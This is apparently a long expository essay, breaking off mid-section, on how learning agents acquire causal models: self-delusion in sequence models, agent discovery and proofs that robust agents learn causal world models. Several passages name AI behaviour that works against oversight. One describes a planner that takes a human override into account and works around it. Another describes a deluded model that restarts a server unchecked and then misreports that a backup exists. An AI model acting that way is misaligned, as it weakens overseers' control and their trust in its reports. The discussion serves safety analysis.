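An observer who cannot read the machine's memory sees a source of heat. Later the source draws power and sends out mostly low-energy particles, and the absorber warms more slowly. The observer can explain this with thermodynamics alone. Work from outside has lowered the entropy of the source, and entropy elsewhere has increased by at least as much.

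Inside the machine, one record lists the energy of each particle fired, and another lists whether it came back. The learning component gets a reward for each returning particle. It learns that low-energy particles return and shifts to firing those.

The 2023 version of *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, which Milburn and Shrapnel wrote with the philosopher Peter Evans, replaces the reward with a drive to waste less energy. Under its simplest feedback rule, each lost particle multiplies p₊, the probability of firing at high energy, by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Returning particles leave p₊ unchanged. If λ is 0.1 and p₊ starts at 0.5, p₊ falls to about 0.17 after ten lost particles and 0.02 after thirty.

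That rule works for this hill, but it is too crude to be a model of it. If the hill were so low that every particle crossed it, p₊ would still fall, even though the energy had no effect on what came back. And if only high-energy particles came back, the rule would push the machine towards firing low-energy ones, and the machine would lose nearly all of them.

The fuller learning machine in the same paper makes predictions. Leaving out a scale factor, it computes

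P(return) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b)),

where x is +1 for a high-energy particle and −1 for a low-energy one. It adjusts the weight w and the bias b to reduce the error between its predictions and the sensor record. What it learns depends on the hill:

| Height of the hill | Low-energy particle | High-energy particle | Settings learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 3 units | Returns | Lost | w negative, b near 0 |
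| Above 3 units | Returns | Returns | w near 0, b positive |
| Below 1 unit | Lost | Lost | w near 0, b negative |

With w = −3 and b = 0, for example, it predicts that a low-energy particle has a 95% chance of returning and a high-energy one a 5% chance. It can therefore still predict what would happen if it fired a high-energy particle, even when it has almost stopped firing them. A planner needs this kind of counterfactual.

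The machine uses data to choose one function from a list, but the list itself doesn't come from the data. A machine with two on/off actuators and one on/off sensor has 16 functions to choose from. Milburn and Shrapnel apply a standard bound from learning theory: a function that fits N random trials has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if N ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln 16). For an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, 58 trials are enough. The machine's builder must still decide whether two actuators and one sensor are enough to describe the situation.

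### Are the causes in the records?

Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that causal relations are relations among the machine's internal records. They first called these relations perspectival because every machine has its own random history, so no two are in the same internal state. This is a weak reason, since machines with different histories learn the same thing about the hill. In the 2023 version, they accept that all machines with the same hardware in the same environment learn the same things, and they base their case for perspectivalism on the hardware.

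Evans and colleagues describe a machine whose only actuator is a light source and whose only sensor is a light detector. It could not detect any structure that light does not reveal. New instruments could extend what it detects, but only if it could operate and read them with the parts it already had. Machines that share hardware will agree about causes, and Evans and colleagues think this agreement gives causal claims a kind of objectivity.

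We can test the argument by varying the hardware and the environment separately. If the hill stays at 2 units, a second machine that fires at 3 and 5 units loses every particle. It learns that energy has no effect on whether a particle returns, whereas the first machine learned that energy determines it. The two machines don't contradict each other, because their combined records show that particles with 1 unit return and particles with 3 or 5 don't. A machine with a finer dial could find the threshold.

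Now suppose somebody raises the hill to 4 units after the first machine has finished learning, when it fires almost only low-energy particles. These particles return as before, so the records look the same and the settings don't change. But a high-energy particle would now return too, and the settings are incorrect for such particles until the machine happens to fire one. The causal relation therefore can't consist in the settings or the records.

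Relabelling raises the same problem. In the 2020 version, the memory writes 1 for a low-energy particle and 1 for a return, so the sensor record copies the actuator record. In the 2023 version, it writes 1 for a high-energy particle, so the sensor record is the opposite of the actuator record. The learned function changes from "same" to "NOT" even though the hill is unchanged. The 2023 version points out that these two functions describe the same physical process under different labels. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that causal relations "just are" the internal settings.

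The dependence on hardware therefore shows that different instruments detect different facts. Evans and colleagues come close to accepting this. They grant Woodward's claim that the causal relations among variables are objective once somebody has chosen the variables. They also adopt Ismael's idea that agents exploit an invariant structure in the world.

Hardware still matters to a designer because it limits which variables a machine can model from its own experience. If no sensor responds to something people care about, the machine's counterfactuals will leave it out, no matter how long the machine learns. A goal that mentions it will have no effect until the designer adds a sensor or some other source of information.

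### Where the agent stops

An actuator does work on whatever is outside the machine, so the account needs a boundary between the machine and its environment. Milburn and Shrapnel think random forces that disturb the sensors are best treated as part of the environment, even when those forces are inside the machine's casing. They hold that scales of space, time and energy determine the boundary objectively, while the 2021 paper with Evans calls the separation a pragmatic choice.

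In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even whether something is an agent depends on choices of this kind. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

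For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For the goal, they point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could be said to have that as its goal. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

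Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument shows that we can judge a system's agency only relative to a frame. They also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but one of their own sources gives a reason to doubt this.

Programs that learn video games often shrink the screen image before choosing a move, and this step can count as part of the program or part of the game. The smallest example in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that such a choice can determine whether a prediction is correct. It has two equally common situations and one available action, which earns 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that merges A and B counts as part of the learner, the prediction is wrong in both situations,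 but if it counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right.

With enough data, a standard guarantee gives a lower bound on average reward of 0.5 under the second description, but only −0.5 under the first. Moving the line therefore changes some quantities in the theory, but not what the learner does or the reward it earns. Jiang also derives a guarantee that does not depend on where the line goes.

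### An experimental test for agents

Experiments on behaviour might help to draw the line between agents and other systems, even if behaviour doesn't depend on where the line is drawn. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy on finding that its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

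The main example is a mouse on ice. It chooses to go left or right, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will start choosing left once it learns this.

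The procedure changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which of them respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and in where the cheese is placed. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the rule stops responding to the ice, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can learn of each change.

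By this test, the crude feedback rule for the hill does not make the machine an agent, because it never raises p₊ whatever the particles do. A machine that predicted returns and fired whichever particle was more likely to come back would pass, but only while it could still learn. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a finished thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but that its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would do that. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with its design process. Likewise, a trained policy whose settings no longer change is an agent only together with the training process that produced it.

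The test also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are either correct or incorrect.

| Variables in the model | What the agent sets | What the agent is trying to get |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
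| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | The right kind of thermometer |

All three models are accurate. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer itself the thing that somebody chose.

More than one way of drawing the line can be acceptable, but some are mistakes. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure rejects that model because the actor would also adapt. The procedure accepts a model with two agents, and Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser model that merges the actor and critic into a single agent, which does have an incentive to influence the world and its reward.

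Moving the line also changes a planner's counterfactuals. If the mouse's choice is the variable it sets, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.70. If its position is the variable it sets, the ice no longer matters and the probability is 0.90. Both are correct answers to different questions. If the ice gets worse and the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30 and choosing left with probability 0.70. A planner that took its position to be under its control would still choose right, and would usually slide left. So experience can show that a planner has drawn the line too far out, because its commands don't reliably set the variable it takes to be under its control.

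A human overseer can play the same role as the ice. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system in which a human may override the agent's decision before it takes effect. If the planner treats its command as the variable it sets, the override is part of the world it models, and the best policy will generally take it into account. If it instead treats the action finally carried out as the variable it sets, it compares its options as though nobody would ever intervene. This second planner makes worse forecasts, but it has no reason to work around the human. Records of past overrides would improve the forecasts, but a designer can't determine from them which of the two planners to build.

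## A sequence model that mistakes its own choice for evidence

Milburn and Shrapnel's machine records what its actuators did separately from what its sensors detected, so it can't mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. A sequence model is a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are the best-known kind. A sequence model usually has only one record, with no separation between actions and observations. If the sequences it learns from show what an expert saw and did, a designer can turn the model into an agent by having it carry out whatever action it predicts the expert would take. Each action then joins the sequence, and the model uses it to predict what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly.

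### The prize-or-frog game

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from many records of the expert playing, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Let L be the location of the prize and A the box someone opens.

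The model predicts correctly when it only observes the expert. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 beforehand, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model has to play. It thinks the expert would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on that choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(L = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

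The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to finding a prize. It would have done the same after picking box 2, but half the time the box it picks will contain a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it replaces the expert's rule with its own. It picks box 1 with some probability q, which is the same wherever the prize is, so q cancels:

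P(L = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

The probability of a prize is then also 1/2, which is correct.

The prize's location is a hidden common cause, or confounder. It affects both which box the expert opens and what is inside that box, so the expert's choice carries information about the contents, while the model's choice does not. The same mistake could happen in more serious tasks. Suppose engineers restart a server only after phoning a colleague to check that a backup exists, and the logs record the restarts but not the phone calls. No restart in the logs loses data. A model trained on them could restart the server without phoning anyone, then infer from its own restart that a backup exists.

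### How the error grows

Over several rounds, the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues show this with a slot machine that has five arms, a standard problem known as a multi-armed bandit. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The model doesn't know, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. Its estimate for an arm that it has just pulled once should depend only on the payout, but it also depends on how the model treats its own choice:

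| Result of the first pull | Estimate if the choice counts as evidence | Estimate if the choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | 82% | 43% |
| The arm doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

A model that conditions on its own choice becomes more confident in an arm that has just given no reward. It treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and the expert would probably have pulled the best arm. That apparent evidence outweighs the missing reward.

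Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, for twenty rounds each time. In one conditioning run, the agent pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times and never tried the best one. In another, it pulled a different wrong arm fourteen times, and in the third it settled on the best arm. In all three runs with interventions, the agent was pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end. Three runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the table shows the reason for the pattern.

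### What the expert's record leaves out

The correct answer in the prize-or-frog game depends on the direction of the arrow between L and A. Ortega and colleagues also consider a variant with that arrow reversed, which would apply if a host waited until somebody chose a box and then put the prize in it.

| | The prize is already in a box | The host puts the prize in the chosen box |
|---|---|---|
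| What the expert's record shows | Box 1 half the time, box 2 half the time, always a prize | The same |
| Chance of a prize, conditioning on the choice | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a prize, treating the choice as an intervention | 1/2 | 1 |

The joint distribution of L, A and the contents is the same in both games, so even a record that included the prize's location would not tell them apart. In the second game, the certainty that was a delusion in the first is justified. (A host who moved the prize on the basis of a prediction of the choice would raise the further difficulties of Newcomb's problem, where evidential decision theory recommends conditioning on one's own action.)

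Ortega and colleagues conclude that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure. That is true for a model that has only the expert's record. But a model that can open boxes itself will soon learn which game it is playing, because frogs appear only in the first game. Which game it is playing is a fact about the host, and as with the unlabelled power supply, whether the planner can discover that fact depends on what actions it can take.

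The model also needs to know which actions were its own. If the expert opened box 1, the prize is certain, but if the model opened it, the chance is 1/2. The difference depends on whether the one who chose had information about the prize, which is a fact everyone can agree on. A bystander who knew that the model had chosen blindly would also say 1/2, so the counterfactuals here don't depend on viewpoint.

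Ortega and colleagues recommend giving an event one symbol when the model observes it and another when the model causes it. With three on/off events, any of which the model might have caused, the number of possible histories rises from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64. They compare this labeling to the way the nervous system sends a copy of each motor command to the senses. The copy keeps the brain from attributing the resulting sensations to something outside, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

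The problem is awkward for language models because either the user or the model could have written any given sentence. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that guesses the menu has cheeseburgers. The user tells it the menu has tacos instead, and it agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the user asks again. Its earlier guess is still in the conversation, where it looks just like a statement by somebody who had read the menu.

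### Two error signals

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and correcting it in two ways. The trainer draws a location for the prize and tells the expert but not the model.

The environment provides the factual signal. After the model opens a box, its prediction of the contents receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what it found. Half of the boxes it opens contain frogs, so the best prediction is a probability of 1/2 for each outcome, which gives an average penalty of about 0.69. A model that was certain of a prize would receive an infinite penalty the first time it found a frog.

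The expert supplies the counterfactual signal by showing what it would have done in the model's place. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, regardless of what the model did. The trainer then discards the expert's answer, and the game continues from the model's own action.

In a second round with the boxes unchanged, the expert would open box 1 again if the model had found the prize there, and box 2 if it had found a frog. The model therefore learns to base its next choice on what was in the box. It could not have learned this from the expert's own records, because they contain no frogs and the expert always opens the same box twice.

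Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence in this way treats all its past actions as interventions. It doesn't need labels for them if every past action in its training was its own, but in a conversation where either party may have written a given sentence, it needs some way to distinguish its own sentences from the other party's.

The method requires an expert who is available throughout training and knows the hidden variable. Recordings can't replace the expert, even if they contain every possible sequence of events. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a later proof that a model can eventually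 recover the expert's behaviour if it trains on the situations that its own actions lead to, whereas models trained on recordings learn to rely on confounded features.

None of this is necessary when the context reveals the hidden variable. If a note on the lid gives the prize's location, the model's choice adds nothing to what it knows, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough to identify the task implicitly, and they expect self-delusion to matter little in such domains.

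### Teachers who know the answer

On-policy self-distillation, a current training method for language models, closely resembles the counterfactual signal. The student attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model that has seen the solution corrects the attempt. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher continued failed attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model and reached the right answer in 77% of cases, against 37% for the student. But the student can at best learn the teacher's average behavior across all the solutions that fit what the student can see. In the prize-or-frog game, this average is 1/2 for each box. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, adds that a teacher given the answer stops hesitating, which makes it a poor example for a student without the answer.

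Sometimes the averaged teacher is useless for training. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the task is to write a string of zeros and ones, and a checker accepts it only if all the digits are the same. A student who writes ten digits at random succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher has a hidden digit and repeats it, so it always succeeds. The hidden digit is independent of what the student has written so far, so the averaged teacher gives zero and one equal probability, and the training changes nothing.

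Yet the student could succeed every time by repeating its own first digit, and recordings of the teacher's strings would teach it to do that. Conditioning on its first choice is harmless here because the checker doesn't use the teacher's digit. As with the host who moves the prize, the first choice determines what counts as success. So the trainer needs to know whether the hidden variable affects the outcome or only the expert's behaviour before choosing between recordings and corrections.

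### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, showed that self-delusion can also be reduced without an expert, by retraining the model on what happens when it acts. They used a padlock with 15 switches, where ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the padlock always opened after they set the switches. The model could learn only the ten fixed digits, but it predicted that the padlock would open even after it had guessed the other five.

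Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, labelled its wrong codes as failures, and trained it on those games. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance that the padlock is open with the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%. We would expect both results if the retraining corrected the model's forecasts but couldn't supply the missing digits.

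They also found a related fault in which the hidden variable is the player's own future behaviour. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. All other sequences lose.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a designer asks it to act as a winner would. Among the random players, one in eight plays three diamonds and wins, while one in four starts with a heart and wins. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the model does so only a third of the time. This is a mistake because, after a first diamond, the model would choose two more and win. It predicts its first move as though a random player would make the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

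Each round of retraining the model on its own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy if the original players tried each action at least some of the time. They also tested retraining on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds.

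In the card game, the planner's counterfactuals depend on the planner in a way they don't with the boxes. "If I started with a diamond, I would win" is false of most random players but true of the retrained model, even though they face the same cards. The model can still learn this by playing.

### Tests on language models

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the rewards its own attempts earn, so it should reduce self-delusion for the same reason. Tests since 2025 mostly support this, though the improvement has other possible explanations.

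Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to the five-armed bandit in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of random button presses in a ten-button game, with the last press repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, however little reward it gave. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and tended to choose the best button it had seen so far. Reinforcement learning cut the share of most-frequent choices from 70% to 35% when there were at most ten repetitions, but the share stayed high when there were many. So a larger model can largely avoid the habit without reinforcement learning, and a small one can keep some of it after it.

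Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its value in a list and add it. The experimenters rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then checked whether it added correctly at turn 100, starting from whatever total it had. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

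Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in their context. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer available and their new reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first. But ignoring past actions is different from treating them as interventions, because a bandit player has to remember which arm it pulled to learn from the payout.

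In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer. His "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate on the model's apparent errors to the success rate on the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason before answering. These models had a marker showing which words were their own, and they were more likely to let an error stand when it carried that marker. Ortega and colleagues wanted such a marker to have the opposite effect.

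Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one. In one version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the blind spot on school mathematics problems fell from 69% to −3% after training on 600,000 examples of reasoning. That training consisted of imitating another model's reasoning, so the Llama model didn't need reinforcement learning of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average without any training. This suggests that many models' training data contained few examples of self-correction, which is a simpler explanation than a confusion about causes.

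Tsui's headline figure also comes from errors he inserted. When he instead used errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model's earlier answer may also be reasonable evidence, because it can reflect work that is no longer in view. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that received advice changed their minds 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% of the time when they couldn't. The difference alone doesn't show which rate is better.

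Models seem able to recognise their own words. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next word or word fragment. Models trained as assistants were much less uncertain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. A version of Llama without assistant training showed no gap. In the OLMo model, the gap first appeared after training on example conversations, and reinforcement learning widened it.

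G. and Lindsey also inserted opening words into Llama's reply and asked it whether somebody had done so. For the five topics where this worked reliably, Llama gave the correct answer a probability of 56% to 99%. When they altered its stored representation of the question to fit the inserted words, that probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. Llama was apparently comparing the text with what it had intended to write. Some caution is warranted because *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports modest detection rates in earlier studies and a tendency for models to answer "yes" to such questions.

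The prize-or-frog game requires a model to recognise an action as its own and not treat it as evidence, and the second requirement still causes trouble in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that errors and invented facts in a model's replies can spread to later ones. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) likewise argues that a model's earlier messages make it less likely on average to answer correctly, because they preserve outdated interpretations of what the user wants.

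A more direct test would be to ask a model how likely a prize is after it chooses blindly, and again after an informed expert chooses. The correct answers are 1/2 and 1. The experiments above didn't include this test. G. and Lindsey also didn't test agents whose own words alternate with documents and software tool outputs, where distinguishing a model's own choices from evidence matters most.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that designers might sometimes leave these faults in place to keep a powerful model mistaken about what it can control. This safeguard would be fragile, because further training on the model's own actions tends to remove the faults. The faults could also mislead the people overseeing the model. For example, the model that restarted the server without checking would sincerely report that there was a backup.

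## What agents must learn in order to adapt to altered environments

In the prize-or-frog game, the model went wrong because the expert's records left out a variable. Even records that include every variable can be insufficient to determine what an action would do.

### Two plants with the same log

Suppose two chemical plants each have a relief valve and an alarm, and each keeps a log of both. In the first plant, the valve opens and closes independently of the alarm, and an open valve tends to set off the alarm. In the second, the alarm goes off independently of the valve and tends to make the valve open.

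The first plant's valve is open half the time. Its alarm sounds 90% of the time when the valve is open and 30% of the time when it is shut. The second plant's alarm sounds 60% of the time. Its valve is open 75% of the time when the alarm is sounding and 12.5% of the time when it is silent. These figures produce identical logs. For example, both logs show an open valve and a sounding alarm together 45% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.75 are both 0.45. The plants differ only when somebody interferes:

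| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds if nobody interferes | 60% | 60% |
| Alarm sounds if somebody wedges the valve shut | 30% | 60% |
| Alarm sounds if somebody wedges the valve open | 90% | 60% |
| Valve is open if somebody keeps the alarm silent | 50% | 12.5% |

A planner that wants fewer alarms should wedge the valve shut in the first plant, but that would achieve nothing in the second. A longer log wouldn't help it choose, because we can write any joint distribution of two variables as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y). A causal arrow in either direction therefore fits the log.

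The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, extends this to all three of Pearl's levels. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal statement. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. The theorem is that the models for which this happens have measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

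*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the higher levels do determine the lower ones, since observing is the same as intervening on nothing.

Experiments can't settle every question at the third level. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% among patients who take a pill and 50% among those who don't. The pill might do nothing, or half the patients might recover only with it and the other half only without it. Every randomised trial would give the same result in both cases, but in the second case the pill harms half the people who take it.

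*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the information about interventions that observational data lacks. Even with unlimited observational data on n on/off variables, describing the results of interventions can take on the order of n² additional bits. The number of pairs of variables grows at the same rate, from 1 pair with two variables to 190 with twenty.

The theorem implies only that some higher-level questions, not necessarily all, can't be answered from data without further assumptions. A modeller who assumes more about how the mechanisms work can sometimes infer the direction of a causal arrow from logged data.

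### What Richens and Everitt proved

The causal hierarchy theorem also doesn't show that an agent needs a causal model to act well. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the theorem concerns the ability to answer every causal question, whereas an agent only has to find a good policy. Neural networks learn many non-causal regularities, and these might be enough. Richens and Everitt asked whether they could be enough for an agent that has to cope with changes to its environment.

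In "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models," Richens and Everitt prove that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of what the best policy would get. If an agent's regret is zero, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of its utility.

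Richens and Everitt use what they call local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value, flipping it or adding 2 to it. They also allow mixtures, where chance decides which local intervention takes place. They exclude more elaborate interventions because defining them would require already knowing the graph. For example, making the second plant's alarm respond to its valve would create a loop.

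The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility directly but not through the rest of the environment. This is true of a program that labels X-rays, but not of a robot that moves furniture.
- The best policy depends on what the environment is like. Otherwise a single policy could be best everywhere, and the agent would have nothing to learn.
- The modeller's list of variables includes all common causes, although the agent may be unable to observe some of them.
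- The environment isn't one of a measure-zero set of exceptions. In one exception, a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average, so the best decision is always the same.

The agent must also do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. This condition is so demanding that probably no existing agent meets it outside small artificial environments.

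A second theorem covers agents that are good but not perfect. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may omit some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones. Conversely, by a third theorem, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. So for this kind of task, learning a causal model is necessary and sufficient for adapting well.

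Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To make good decisions in this ward and in every ward with a different treatment, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The new theorem is much stronger than the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The "model" in the older theorem is only a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule could assign the same action to all of them. Under the new theorem, the agent's policies must contain enough information to predict the results of interventions.

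The positive and negative results together limit what training can do. If a designer could train an agent on the plants' log alone to cope with any interference in either plant, we could work out the direction of the arrow from the agent's policies, and so from the log. The causal hierarchy theorem rules that out unless the training method brings in further assumptions. A little more data can be enough, though. With valve readings from a period when somebody kept the alarm silent, the agent could tell whether the valve was open 50% or 12.5% of the time.

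### Recovering the model from changes of policy

The proof finds the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose a dispatcher decides each hour whether to send an engineer to the first plant. It scores 1 if it sends one while the alarm is sounding, or sends nobody while the alarm is silent, and 0 otherwise. It can't see the valve or the alarm, but it knows what interventions people are making. We know its scores and want to find out what it knows about the plant.

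We tell it that somebody has wedged the valve shut with probability q, and has otherwise set off the alarm by hand. If p is the chance that the alarm sounds with the valve shut, the overall chance of an alarm is

pq + (1 − q).

The dispatcher should send an engineer when this chance is above ½. It sends one when q is 0, because the alarm is certainly sounding, but not when q is 1, because the chance is only 30%. As we raise q, the dispatcher stops sending one at q = 5/7. Setting the expression equal to ½ gives p = 1 − 1/(2q), and substituting q = 5/7 gives p = 0.3, the correct figure.

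With the valve wedged open, the dispatcher would send an engineer anyway, so we mix that intervention with silencing the alarm by hand. The dispatcher now switches at 5/9, which implies a 90% chance of an alarm. Since wedging the valve open or shut changes how often the alarm sounds, the arrow must run from the valve to the alarm. In the second plant, the chance of an alarm is 60% whether the valve is wedged open or shut. A perfect dispatcher would send an engineer in both cases, so we would mix each intervention with silencing the alarm, and the dispatcher would switch at 5/6 each time.

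The probabilities for the first plant come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025). For a longer chain of causes, the procedure starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works upstream. To test whether one variable directly affects another, it holds the rest fixed except those on the path to the score, whose behaviour is already known from earlier steps.

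Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden on/off variables, with an arrow between them in a random direction, and an agent with two possible decisions. To imitate imperfection, they had the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

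This is good evidence that the procedure works with imperfect agents, at least in tiny environments. But Richens and Everitt calculated the simulated agent's policies from the true environment, so the result isn't evidence that training produces such agents.

### Decisions that change the environment

Most planners do affect their environments, so the first assumption in the list excludes most cases that matter for planning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents able to adapt must have learned the causal model in these cases too.

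A workshop paper on the same result, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), shows what this can require, using the example of a sprinkler controller that knows what month it is. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The controller gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler. The recovery procedure takes as given which variables the decision directly affects and how they respond. In this example, that includes how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of rain and sprinkling.

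So the procedure can recover how the month affects rain, but somebody has to supply the sprinkler's effect on the grass, which is the part of the model a sprinkler controller most needs. A good controller has presumably learned this effect, but the procedure can't prove that it has, because the procedure starts with that information.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider several agents in one environment. Under certain conditions, the policies of a single adaptable agent are enough to recover the whole causal model. An observer can then use the model to calculate the best policies for all the other agents, even if they observe different things and control different variables. This helps the realist's case, because what one agent has to learn about the environment is also what the others need to know.

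### Long-range goals

An observer can change the agent's goal instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider environments that the agent can fully observe, with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The observer wants to recover the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

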